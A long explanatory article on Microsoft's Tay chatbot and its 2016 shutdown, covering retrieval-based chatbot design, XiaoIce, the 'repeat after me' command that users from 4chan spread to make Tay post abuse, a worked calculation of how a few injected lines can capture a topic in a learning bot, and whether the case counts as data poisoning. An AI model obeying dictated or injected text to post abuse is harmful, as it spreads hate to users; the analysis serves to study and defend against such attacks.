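# Microsoft's Tay and the chatbot failures that followed it

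## Tay's design, launch and shutdown

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took down about 16 hours later. In that time, users got it to post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. The episode has since been the standard example of a failed chatbot launch. Microsoft apologised but never published a technical account of the fault, so much of what people repeat about how Tay worked is guesswork by outsiders.

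### Who built it, for whom and from what

Microsoft's Technology and Research group built Tay with the team behind the company's search engine, Bing. The bot's purpose was research on "conversational understanding", and its intended audience was people aged 18 to 24 in the United States, according to the "about" page on Tay's website, which a user copied into a discussion on Product Hunt, a site about new products. But Kati London, the researcher who led the development, told BuzzFeed News, "It's really designed to be entertainment." The BuzzFeed reporter had been trying the bot for a week before the launch. Microsoft gave Tay the personality of a 19-year-old American girl.

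People could talk to Tay on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. According to Windows Central, Tay told jokes, gave horoscopes, played games and commented on pictures that users sent.

Microsoft described Tay's source material in only a few sentences, which OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quotes most fully. The company said the main source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", and that staff, including improvisational comedians, had also written lines. It did not say which public data it used or what the team filtered out. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) pointed out on launch day that Microsoft had also given no detail of the kind of AI involved. When NPR (2016) asked about the algorithm a day later, Microsoft declined to comment.

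MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) asserts that Tay's training set was "a bunch of nasty tweets". The article offers no evidence for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it cleaned and filtered the data. The phrase may refer to the messages that users sent after the launch, in which case the two accounts describe different data.

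### How chatbots produced a reply

The oldest way to make a program converse is to write its replies in advance. Eliza, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in 1966, searched each message for keywords and patterns and answered from a script. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) reprints an exchange in which a user types that her boyfriend made her come here, and Eliza swaps the pronouns and returns the sentence as a question. A reply that a programmer writes in advance and a matching pattern triggers is called rule-based. Such replies rarely embarrass anyone, but the script covers only what its writer thought of, and it grows without end. Shum and colleagues name the size of the scripts as the main weakness of Alice, a program Richard Wallace created in 1995.

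New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* says, roughly, that developers turned to machine learning because conversation is too unruly for hand-written rules. A machine learning program instead picks up patterns from large amounts of data. For chatbots around 2016, that often meant a retrieval-based design, in which the bot answers with a stored line that fits the message. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce worked this way, and its makers have described it in detail.

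Each entry in the store pairs a message that someone sent with the reply it received. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists social networks, public forums, bulletin boards and news comments as sources of these pairs. When a new message comes in, the software searches the store for similar messages, by keyword and by meaning, and retrieves up to 400 candidate replies. A ranking program then orders the candidates by how well they suit the conversation and the bot's character. If none is suitable, the bot uses a line that an editor wrote.

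A bot like that can only send replies that a person or the bot itself has already written, so what it says depends almost entirely on what goes into the store. Zhou and colleagues say they removed pairs with inappropriate content or personal information, and kept only those whose replies fitted the character they wanted.

A program can also compose its answer, one word after another. XiaoIce got a component of this kind in August 2017, more than a year after Tay. A neural network, which is a web of simple calculations whose numbers (the "weights") come out of training, estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the user's message and the words of the reply so far. If the message is *Q* and the reply *R* consists of the words *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, then, leaving out the extra terms that Zhou and colleagues include for the user's mood and the bot's persona, the probability of the whole reply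 is

$$p(R\mid Q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(r_t\mid Q,\,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

The probability of a sequence of words is the chance of the first word multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the last word. The software tries several promising sequences and passes up to 20 to the ranking step, which compares them with the stored lines.

Today's large language models, the basis of Bing Chat, GPT-4o and Grok, do the same calculation on a much larger scale. They are trained on very large amounts of text of all kinds, and their replies depend on the whole conversation so far and on standing instructions from the developer (the "system prompt"). They do not store prewritten replies, though they can reproduce passages that appeared often in training.

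Language models and retrieval-based chatbots differ in what a user can change, and this is the difference that matters most for the story of Tay. A language model's weights are normally frozen while people use it. Somebody who types abuse at it affects the rest of that conversation, because the model reads the earlier turns, but the next person gets the same model as before. The company may save the conversations and decide to train a later version on them, but that takes time. With a retrieval-based chatbot, adding a user's sentence to the store can take a moment, and from then on anyone might get it as an answer. Live learning means changing what a bot says to everybody based on what users are telling it now. Retrieval doesn't require live learning, but it makes it very easy.

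### XiaoIce

XiaoIce, whose name means "Little Ice", appeared on the messaging service WeChat on 29 May 2014, and within 72 hours users had added it to 1.5 million group chats. Its makers wanted it to be a companion more than a useful tool. According to Microsoft's *Much more than a chatbot*, the team discarded data from people asking for facts or giving simple commands and kept data that would help build a personality. They measured success by how long people kept talking to it. Zhou and colleagues put the average at 19 exchanges per session for the August 2015 version and 23 for the August 2016 version, compared with one to three for digital assistants. XiaoIce had the character of a sometimes sulky teenage girl and offered a 33-day course for users who had just gone through a breakup. A television station, Dragon TV, used it to present the weather.

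Yongdong Wang, the Microsoft manager in charge, explained the principle behind XiaoIce in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016), two months before Tay. When two people chat, he wrote, a similar conversation has quite possibly taken place already, and "we just have to find it". He wrote that 26 percent of the data in the core chat software now came from XiaoIce's own conversations with people, and with evident pride called this a "self-learning and self-growing loop". By 2018, according to Zhou and colleagues, the bot took 70 percent of its replies from its own past conversations. So when Tay launched, Microsoft was already running a chatbot that reused its users' talk, and considered it a great success.

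How successful XiaoIce was depends on a figure that writers on Tay often misreport. Some credit it with 40 million conversations and others with 40 million users, and the second reading is better. Vanian (2016), in *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions*, reported on 10 March 2016 that the bot was chatting with 15 million of its 40 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote of "some 40 million people" in a blog post that Santa Clara University quotes. Zhou and colleagues count more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015, more than 250 times the disputed figure. Even as a count of people, 40 million is generous, since many followers never wrote to the bot. Fifteen million is probably a fairer count of the people who talked to XiaoIce on Weibo.

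Tay was Microsoft's attempt to repeat this in English. In the same blog post, his apology for Tay, Lee wrote that XiaoIce had made Microsoft wonder whether a similar bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". Microsoft did not say whether Tay used XiaoIce's software or only its idea, so XiaoIce's design is only a clue to Tay's.

XiaoIce operated in a different environment from Tay. In *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, Vanian (2016) argues that XiaoIce stayed polite because it drew its language from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would soon have stopped anyone who tried to corrupt it. This is plausible but untested, and there are other explanations. Wang says that most of XiaoIce's conversations were about private matters, which gives a prankster no audience. The filters that Zhou and colleagues describe may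 also have done much to keep it polite, if they were already in place by then.

### The promise that Tay would learn

Microsoft's publicity encouraged people to think that Tay learned in real time. Microsoft wrote on the website, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," and both newspapers and pranksters took this as an invitation. Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016) reports that the bot's Twitter biography made much the same promise.

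Most retellings drop the second half of the website's sentence, which said that the experience could in this way become more personal for the user. Tay could build a simple profile of each person, and CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* lists what went into it: nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. A bot can remember one user's favourite food without changing what it says to anyone else. Microsoft also said on the website that it might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year to improve the service. That is equally consistent with live learning and with engineers reviewing the logs months later.

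Better evidence that Tay was learning came after things had gone wrong. In a statement on 24 March, quoted by The Verge (2016), Microsoft said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The natural reading is that Tay was learning during those 16 hours and that this had something to do with its inappropriate responses. Microsoft did not say what kind of learning it meant, or how one user's message could end up in a reply to another.

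Outsiders have been more definite about how Tay worked. The website Ftrain describes it as copying bits of what people typed, adding them to a database of stock phrases and rearranging them. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) similarly describes a plan to release the bot and let it find patterns in its conversations, which it would then imitate in later ones. Both descriptions would account for what people saw, but nothing in either suggests that the writer had inside knowledge of the system.

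Tay relied at least partly on scripted replies. TechRadar's *We played 'Would You Rather' with Tay, Microsoft's AI chat bot* reports that the word "rather" kept starting a built-in game when the reporter tried to ask Tay questions, so the reporter had to write "prefer" instead. This is a rule-based response to a keyword, like those in Weizenbaum's ELIZA. Tay most likely combined several systems, as XiaoIce did, and any of them could have produced a given post.

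### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay published its first post, a cheerful "Hello World", on Wednesday 23 March. Know Your Meme, a website that catalogues internet jokes, lists the time as 8:14 a.m. but gives no time zone. For the first few hours Tay bantered with users. It told one that its creators were scientists in a Microsoft lab and that it supposed they were its parents.

The tone changed after a post on the message board 4chan linked to the account and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynist and antisemitic language. Some users gave Tay a "repeat after me" command, which made it post whatever they dictated, though not every offensive post came from this command. Tay's posts denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler and insulted women, including a well-known game developer. One post, since deleted, claimed that "bush did 9/11 and Hitler would have done a better job" than the president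 at the time, whom it called by a racist insult.

By the time Microsoft stopped Tay, the account had more than 50,000 followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review. IEEE Spectrum puts the number of tweets at "more than 95,000". Over 16 hours, 96,000 tweets is an average of 100 a minute, too many for any moderation team Microsoft might plausibly have had on duty to read before they were posted.

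Nobody seems to have established how many of the 96,000 tweets were abusive, though even half of one percent would have been several hundred. IEEE Spectrum describes "a troubling percentage" but gives no figure. The widely shared screenshots were chosen by people looking for the worst tweets, and Microsoft soon began deleting offensive posts, which probably made counting harder.

The account signed off just after midnight with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". That was a little under 16 hours after its first post, if The Verge and Know Your Meme used the same time zone. Microsoft took Tay offline early that Thursday and said it was making some adjustments. Lee apologized on Friday and promised that Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

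### The return on 30 March

Tay began posting again by accident in the early hours of Wednesday 30 March, within a week of its shutdown. One tweet was about smoking drugs in front of the police. The account then got stuck and sent "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, reports that Tay was talking to itself and several other accounts, and that its tweets filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. It had four times as many followers as when Microsoft took it offline.

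Microsoft told CNBC that it had put the bot online inadvertently during testing, but did not explain the loop. The tweets read like a prepared line for users who send messages too quickly, and they mentioned Tay's own username. The software may have treated each tweet as a new message to Tay, so that every warning set off the next. This is a guess, but if it is right, the relapse was a different sort of failure from the first, because such a loop needs no hostile users and no learning.

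The posts soon stopped, and Microsoft made the account private. It never relaunched the bot. In December 2016, Microsoft released a more cautious successor, Zo. In March 2017, Xuedong Huang, one of the company's senior AI engineers, told a conference near Seattle that Tay was gone.

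## How users got Tay to post abuse

Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from two people who reviewed the tweets in the days afterward. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, noticed that users were dictating lines to the bot. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, traced the trick to a 4chan board and published a timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He had no access to Tay's code or Microsoft's records, and he wrote that his claims were extrapolations that someone might prove wrong.

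### From the first thread to "repeat after me"

The board was /pol/, where anyone can post without an account or a real name, and regulars enjoy provoking people they consider mainstream or politically correct. Its first thread about Tay started at 11:00 on 23 March. For almost six hours, people tried to provoke the bot more or less at random. Some of the answers made them laugh, but Thomas saw no sign that anyone understood how Tay worked or that their abuse was changing it.

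At about 16:50, a Twitter user accidentally discovered the phrase "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that they worked.

Ottenheimer's *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016) describes how users got Tay to post abuse. A user wrote "repeat after me", and Tay answered that it would do its best. The user then sent a sentence, which Tay posted under its own name, and shared a screenshot of that last post alone. Ottenheimer compares this to recording your own voice, playing it back and pointing at the tape recorder as though it were alive. Anyone who opened the thread could see what had happened, because the users had not bothered to delete their prompts, but the prompts were missing from the screenshots in news stories.

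Microsoft's deletions then made checking harder. The company also blocked users who had prompted the offensive tweets, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*. Thomas took one of his examples from Google's saved copy of a Twitter page.

Thomas gives no time zone for the threads, but he stamped several updates to the same post in Pacific time, so the thread times may be Pacific too. Tay's first post (8:14 a.m.) and its sign-off (just after midnight) also have no stated zone, but the article that gives the sign-off, The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), has updates in Eastern time. If Thomas used Pacific time and the other two times are Eastern, users found the command at 7:50 p.m. Eastern, more than eleven hours into the run, and had a little over four hours to use it. If all the times are in the same time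 zone, they found it after about eight and a half hours and had just over seven left. Either way, more than half of Tay's first run was over before anyone could make it say whatever they liked.

*Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) has a table of tweets that dates "humans are super cool" to 8:32 p.m. on 23 March and "Hitler was right" to 11:45 a.m. on 24 March. Tay had been offline for hours by late morning on the 24th in the United States, so these times must come from another time zone. The two tweets are 15 hours and 13 minutes apart, and Tay ran for a little under 16 hours, so the friendly one must belong to roughly the first 40 minutes. The table's clock must therefore be about 12 hours ahead of Tay's. Perth and Singapore were exactly 12 hours ahead of Eastern time that week, which makes Eastern the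 better guess for Tay's clock.

After this correction, the three hateful tweets in the table fall at about 9 p.m., 11:41 p.m. and 11:45 p.m. All three came after the instructions appeared on /pol/, whichever time zone Thomas used. Somebody could therefore have dictated them, but the table leaves out the messages Tay was answering, so it doesn't show whether anyone did. The paper's text says Tay went from liking humans to hating everybody "in minutes", but the table puts those two tweets more than twelve hours apart.

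### How coordinated the attack was

Microsoft gave more than one explanation on 24 March. Its statement in The Verge mentioned only the kinds of interactions "some people" were having with Tay, not an organised group. Another statement that day, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, described a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee's apology the next day used a stronger phrase, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", which BBC's *Tay* repeated. In the passage that Mind Matters (2018) reprints, Lee wrote that these people had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" about this specific attack, but he did not name the vulnerability. Statt, in *Microsoft apologizes for ‘offensive and hurtful tweets’ from its AI bot*, reported the general belief that the vulnerability was the "repeat after me" function and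 that /pol/ had misused it.

In *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, Jesse Walker (2016), an editor at the libertarian magazine Reason, did not believe that the abuse was a coordinated plot. He allowed that some users might have worked together, but thought that outsiders constantly mistake a subculture's spontaneous habits for a conspiracy. He quoted a Twitter user who pointed out that people don't need to coordinate to post silly things at a chatbot. Walker found it odd that people who build artificial intelligence, a field that relies on behaviour emerging without a central plan, would assume there had been such a plan.

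Walker was writing on 24 March, before Thomas had published anything, and the timeline partly supports both him and Lee. In the first hours, users seem to have been amusing themselves. After 16:55 they had a shared method, posted where anyone could read it, and a 4chan post had also urged people to flood the account with abuse. So there was coordination in the weak sense that people with the same target pooled what they had found. But no one has produced evidence of a plan, a division of labour or an agreed list of lines to dictate. Ftrain sensibly left the question open, writing that people had done this "acting together or separately". On the published evidence, Walker is closer to the truth than Lee, though he underrates how much effect one set of instructions can have.

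What a company should prepare for depends on whether the abuse comes from a coordinated group or a publicly shared method. If a small group is acting together, staff can look for accounts that behave alike and ban them. Bans do much less when the method is a three-word phrase on a public message board, because the next person to read it can start using it at once. "Repeat after me" is a children's game that requires no skill, and with tens of thousands of people talking to Tay, somebody was bound to try it. It is surprising that users took more than eight hours to discover it.

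### Copying, stored lines and live learning

A chatbot can come to say something vile in several ways, and they need different fixes. The simplest is copying on command, where a rule recognises "repeat after me" and the bot posts whatever the user sends next. The thread then shows the same words in the user's previous message. Nothing carries over to other users, and the bot replies normally again once the user stops dictating. A programmer can fix this by deleting the rule, or keep the feature and filter the dictated text before the bot posts it.

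The bot may also use an offensive line that was in its store before launch. Users who have said nothing offensive then get offensive answers from the first hour, and no more often after an attack than before. A fresh copy of the bot would behave the same way. The usual repair is to clean the store, but this misses harmless lines that become offensive next to the wrong message. Rivas and colleagues list a tweet in which Tay captioned a picture of a Nazi leader "swag alert". Nobody reviewing a list of captions would have removed that one. To stop it, the software would have had to check the caption and the picture together. A program that composes its own sentences can make the same kind of mistake by combining harmless words or phrases.

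When a bot learns from live conversations, a phrase that one user typed turns up later in a reply to a stranger. The bot did not use the phrase before the attack, and it keeps using it after the attackers leave. Deleting a command doesn't fix this, because the phrase is already in the bot's stored data. The company has to restore an earlier copy of that data and review new messages before adding them.

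Thomas quotes a developer on the discussion site Hacker News whose bot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he activated it. The developer had the logs, so he could match the bot's remarks to the one vitriolic user who had supplied them, which nobody outside Microsoft could do for Tay. He left the bot running to see whether it would recover. Some months later, after a lot of other conversation, it had improved a lot but still made occasional racist remarks.

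These mechanisms can also work together. If the software saves everything the bot posts, it also saves any sentence a user dictates with the command, and the bot may repeat that sentence to strangers the next day. This is plausible for a Microsoft chatbot, since XiaoIce reused its own past conversations.

Checking Tay's posts before they went out would have helped against all the methods users had for getting it to post abuse. Azeem Azhar, whom Business Insider consulted as an AI expert for *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, suggested a blacklist of terms or a narrower range of replies. He also thought staff could have moderated Tay by hand for the first few days, though this would have slowed its responses. Such checks can stop abusive posts whatever the cause, which makes them useful in an emergency, but for the same reason they give engineers little information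 about the underlying fault.

### How a few lines can take over a topic

Live learning is dangerous because attackers need to contribute only a tiny part of the bot's data. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes the simplest possible retrieval-based chatbot with live learning, which is not Tay's known design.

Suppose the store holds 10,000 lines, of which 5 are about some topic. When a message on that topic arrives, the software picks at random among the lines that match. Attackers now send 45 messages on the topic, and the software stores them all. The store has grown to 10,045 lines, and the attackers wrote less than half of one percent of it. On this topic, however, there are now 50 lines and 45 of them are theirs, so a stranger who brings it up gets an attacker's line 90 percent of the time. In general, with *m* honest lines on the topic and *a* added ones,

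$$\text{attackers' share of replies}=\frac{a}{m+a}$$

In the formula, the number of honest lines on the topic limits the attackers' share of the replies, and the size of the whole store has no effect. With 500 honest lines instead of 5, the same 45 messages would have given the attackers about 8 percent of the replies, and they would have needed 4,500 messages to reach 90 percent.

Cleaning a bot's data before launch, as Microsoft said it had done, can therefore make the bot easier to capture on the subjects that worried its makers. Removing every line about a sensitive subject brings *m* down to zero. If the bot then learns from the public without filtering what comes in, the first line anyone adds on that subject is the only match, and the bot uses it every time.

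The takeover is also hard to spot from inside. A reviewer who reads 100 random lines of the store has only about a 36 percent chance of seeing any of the 45. Test conversations will also mostly miss the problem if few of them touch the topic.

Real software usually ranks the matching lines instead of picking one at random. A program trained to rank pleasant replies higher might put crude abuse last. But with a program that ranks lines just by how closely they match the question, an attacker who guesses the question needs to write only one line to fit it.

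Researchers have found that small shares can be enough for other kinds of system too. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes a case about a very large training dataset that consists of web addresses. Researchers bought some addresses that had expired, which would have let them change what later users of the dataset downloaded. According to the entry, poisoning as little as 0.01 percent of the data can make such an attack succeed. The attackers' share in the invented example is about 45 times as large.

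### What the tweets show

Much of Tay's abuse, and probably most of the worst of it, was copied from other users. Ottenheimer wrote on flyingpenguin that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation". He asked readers to demand the whole thread whenever someone showed them an objectionable tweet. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies. Thomas quotes the Guardian as writing that, "in most cases", Tay was only repeating other users.

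These writers' estimates differ, from "many" to "most" to "almost always", and none of them published a count. Ottenheimer posted a small selection of exchanges, which he called non-random. He also wrote that The Verge had reached the same conclusion, but that is not quite right, because its article goes straight on to tweets that nobody dictated.

The best known of these replies came from an ordinary conversation highlighted by the Guardian. A user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge found others. When people tweeted the name Bruce Jenner at Tay, it called Caitlyn Jenner a hero and a beautiful woman in one reply and denied that she was a real woman in another. Within 15 hours, Tay called feminism a "cancer" and also said "i love feminism now".

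One case is useful because the MIT Technology Review reporter who described it took part in the exchange and knew what had come before. The founder of a video app had asked Tay to summarise an encyclopedia entry. The reporter told him Tay was unlikely to manage it, because it had already failed to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's. Tay replied to both of them with a short sentence accusing Swift of rape. Swift's name had come from the reporter's message, but nothing the reporter describes in the exchange contained the accusation.

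So users did not dictate all of Tay's abusive tweets. These tweets do not show that Tay was learning from its attackers, although The Verge took them as a sign that some of the abuse was "sinking in". Thomas thought the Gervais reply was a typical machine-made sentence, put together wrongly from pieces of a large body of text. His parallel example had Gervais learning religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. People on the internet had been writing about Hitler and atheism long before 23 March. The contradictory replies about Jenner and feminism also look as if they came from a store of remarks by people who disagreed with each other.

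One would need to know what data Tay held at launch to tell which material it picked up afterward. New America argues that releasing training data would let outsiders check it for bias and accuracy, though at some risk to privacy. Releasing Tay's data would also have let them check whether it already contained the line about Jenner.

Thomas first wrote in his post on Exploring Possibility Space that the dictated text had gone into Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse and remix it, and that every further conversation strengthened it. In an update stamped 5:25 p.m., he withdrew this because he had searched for later uses of the text and found none. It now seemed to him that Tay had repeated the words only once, on command. At 6:45 he noted a Business Insider report that only some of the offensive tweets were repeats, but objected that its pictures seemed to come from the trolls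 themselves. Fifteen minutes later he had found the Gervais reply and conceded that this one was not a repeat.

His failure to find reuse is perhaps only weak evidence, because he searched alone for a short time while Microsoft was deleting tweets, and he could not see private conversations on Kik or GroupMe. The early hours on /pol/ are better evidence. Users there sent Tay abuse for almost six hours, and by Thomas's account this had no noticeable effect. If Tay had worked like the bot in the invented example, a few dozen messages would have been enough to capture a topic. This makes it unlikely that Tay learned quickly and without a filter. It may have learned slowly, for instance by adding a day's conversations overnight, or it may have screened out most of the messages it received.

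The evidence that Tay learned abuse from users is mostly testimony. One of Microsoft's 24 March statements linked the inappropriate responses to learning. Walker went further and asserted that Tay drew on users' racist remarks when it answered other people. He inferred this from a developer's comment to BuzzFeed that more conversation made Tay better at speaking "to you" in an appropriate and relevant way. That comment, like the promise on Tay's website, may describe only a bot that adapts to each user separately.

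An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog claimed to have worked on Tay at an early stage and to have left because of the direction it took. The commenter said that Tay was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI, and that blaming it made as much sense as blaming Google for an offensive result after a "googlebomb", a campaign to push a chosen page up the rankings. The description of Tay as a search engine fits a retrieval-based design. The comparison is odd, though, because a googlebomb works by changing the material that the search engine ranks, which is close to what people mean by poisoning. Nobody has verified who the commenter was, so the remark is weak evidence either way.

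### Where the command came from

Thomas thought that "repeat after me" had to trigger a rule-based reply, because it is an order and the rest of Tay's talk was chat. This seems right, since Tay had other such rules, including a prepared answer about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game world. He guessed that the command was left over from development, when engineers might have used it to feed the bot text and watch the effect. If they did, the dictated text would have entered the learning system, as he had claimed before withdrawing the claim. He later suggested that the command might instead date from before the full system was working.

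A reader then told him that chatbots had offered this feature in the 1990s. Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) traces it to Wallace's Alice, whose rules anyone may copy and reuse. He found a 2001 version of the rules with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and tried the phrases on a public copy of Alice. He inferred from the results that Tay used the Alice rules or something similar.

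Tay's behavior is a poor match for Alice's. Alice did return the user's words after "Repeat this", but "repeat after me", the phrase that worked on Tay, produced only three dots. In the 2001 rules, the answer to that phrase is a request to stop playing word games. Tay instead agreed and waited for the next message, and any programmer could write a rule for that in a few minutes without borrowing it. Tay's cheerful promise to do its best also suggests that someone wrote the command for the public, perhaps as another game, rather than as an engineer's tool that was later forgotten. Thomas was clear that he was inferring the connection, but Ottenheimer called it "scientific proof" when retelling it.

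### Tay as a case of data poisoning

Security writers have mostly accepted the explanation that Thomas withdrew. In the July 2026 version of ATLAS, MITRE still lists the episode as "Tay Poisoning" and names "4chan Users" as the attackers. Data poisoning means planting material in the data a system learns from, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. According to the entry, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, and the attackers skewed that data with the "repeat after me" function. Tay then repeated the abusive language unprompted to innocent users. MITRE presents this combination of dictation and live learning as established fact.

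The entry names Microsoft as the party that reported the case, which is the one point in its favour. Microsoft and MITRE released the first version of the catalogue in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and Yee Wei Law of the University of South Australia says it was renamed in 2021. Somebody at Microsoft may well have known how Tay learned and passed it on. But the entry's references are Lee's apology, the IEEE Spectrum article and two other incident catalogues. None of them is a technical account by the people who built the bot, and the entry cites no tweet in which Tay repeated one user's dictated words to another user.

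Academic papers have repeated the same claim. Rivas and colleagues write that Tay would learn a phrase given through "repeat after me" and add it to its vocabulary, but they offer no new evidence. They also write that every conversation went into a database and was used to retrain the model, citing Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016). That article is about how people perceived Tay's personality and actions, and its summary assumes that Tay learned from Twitter users. The claim now appears in teaching material such as eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, which uses Tay as its first example.

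The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, which collects 28 reports on Tay, classifies the case differently, under exposure to toxic content. It also lists the case as a robustness failure, meaning that the system behaved unsafely because of the inputs it received. That description applies whether Tay learned the abuse or only copied it.

MITRE's ATLAS files Tay under *Poison Training Data*, a technique in which the attacker has to modify the data that an AI model uses or the labels attached to it. Getting a bot to repeat a sentence changes neither, so it does not meet that definition. The published tweets suggest that Tay produced much of the abuse by copying users on command, and at least some of the rest from stored or badly combined material. Tay may also have learned from the attackers during the conversations, as Microsoft's wording hints, but no outsider has documented a case. "Repeat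 after me" would still have worked if Microsoft had frozen everything Tay knew on the morning of 23 March, so engineers who know Tay only as a poisoning attack may wrongly conclude that a bot is safe once it stops learning from the public.

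## What Microsoft said about its testing

Microsoft said very little about how it tested Tay, and whether it could have caught "repeat after me" before the launch depends on that testing. Of its statements in 2016 and 2017, only Peter Lee's apology describes any tests, and it does so in two sentences.

### The statements in order

Microsoft sent reporters two statements on 24 March and opened both by calling Tay a machine learning project. In the earlier one, which Ingram (2016) quoted in Fortune at about 11 a.m. Eastern time, the company then linked the inappropriate responses to Tay's learning. In the later one, printed in BuzzFeed News' *Racist Twitter Bot Went Awry Due To “Coordinated Effort” By Users*, the spokesperson dropped that sentence, called Tay "as much a social and cultural experiment, as it is technical" and blamed users for abusing its "commenting skills".

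The new wording moved the blame from the software to the users, though Microsoft may just have found the 4chan threads in the meantime. "Commenting skills" could refer to the "repeat after me" command, the captions Tay wrote for pictures, or its replies in general. BuzzFeed News also asked why Microsoft had not filtered words like "holocaust", and the spokesperson had no immediate explanation.

Lee apologized a day later in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had put in "a lot of filtering", run "extensive user studies with diverse user groups", and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions to make conversations with it a positive experience. He said Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", and he took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

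Lee did not say who took part in the studies, how many people there were, or whether anyone had asked them to make Tay misbehave. The term "stress-tested" is also ambiguous. In software, it often means flooding a system with traffic to see whether it stays up, and a bot can pass that test regardless of what it posts.

Lee also never said that Microsoft had skipped adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave before its release. If anything, his remark about preparing for abuse suggests that the team did some. Others inferred from Tay's failure that such tests were missing or inadequate. Bass (2016) wrote five days later in *Clippy's Back* that Microsoft "simply didn't prepare for the usual Internet trolls", which contradicts Lee.

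Lili Cheng, who ran the lab that developed Tay, told Bass in an interview before the launch, "I know we will get it wrong. Tay is going to offend somebody." Tay had captioned a selfie of Cheng herself "cougar in the room", so it was easy to predict that the bot would offend somebody. Her remark is weak evidence that Microsoft expected anything as serious as Holocaust denial, though critics could read it that way.

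After the shutdown, Cheng told Bass that the team had been "probably overfocused" on technical challenges when much of the challenge was social. Women of IxD's *Lili Cheng* quotes her as saying in April that bots aren't bad, but their makers need to give more thought to the humans. She didn't say in either remark what the team had tested.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke about Tay at Build, the company's conference for software developers, on 30 March, the day of the bot's accidental return. According to the official transcript, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (Nadella and Myerson, 2016), he said that technology should get "the best of humanity, not the worst", that Tay "was not up to this mark", and that Microsoft was "back to the drawing board". Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards* lists "inclusive and respectful"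 among the principles he set out, but the transcript has "inclusive and impactful".

At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* in 2017, Nadella said that Tay had influenced Microsoft's design principles. Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* reports that Nadella said the company had to take accountability and, above all, be able to "foresee these attacks". He said Microsoft was still working on how to test an AI system, among other things, but he did not say what had been wrong with the tests of Tay.

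### What the critics blamed

Most of the press stories sampled in the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the trouble. The stories differed on what Microsoft should have done, and the specialists also disagreed.

On the day Microsoft took Tay down, Caroline Sinders, who tested and designed chatbot software for a living, called it a design failure in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016). She wrote that if people can teach a bot to be racist, that is bad design "and that's on you". Her best evidence was that Tay had careful prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. The team had therefore foreseen trouble with at least one subject and prepared for it. Sinders found no such care with domestic violence, rape or Gamergate, although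 Tay did have a prepared answer about Gamergate, which Microsoft may have added during the day.

Microsoft had made some effort to prepare Tay for certain words or topics, but for too few of them. The Garner answers are also evidence against the view of Kristian Hammond, an AI researcher at Northwestern University, who told the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016) that the company seemed to have made no such effort.

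Sinders considered the users' behavior normal. She wrote that people push at any machine to find out where it breaks, just as players run into walls in video games, and that engineers need to know what those people find. In her view, a designer who counts on polite conversation, especially on Twitter, has misunderstood the job.

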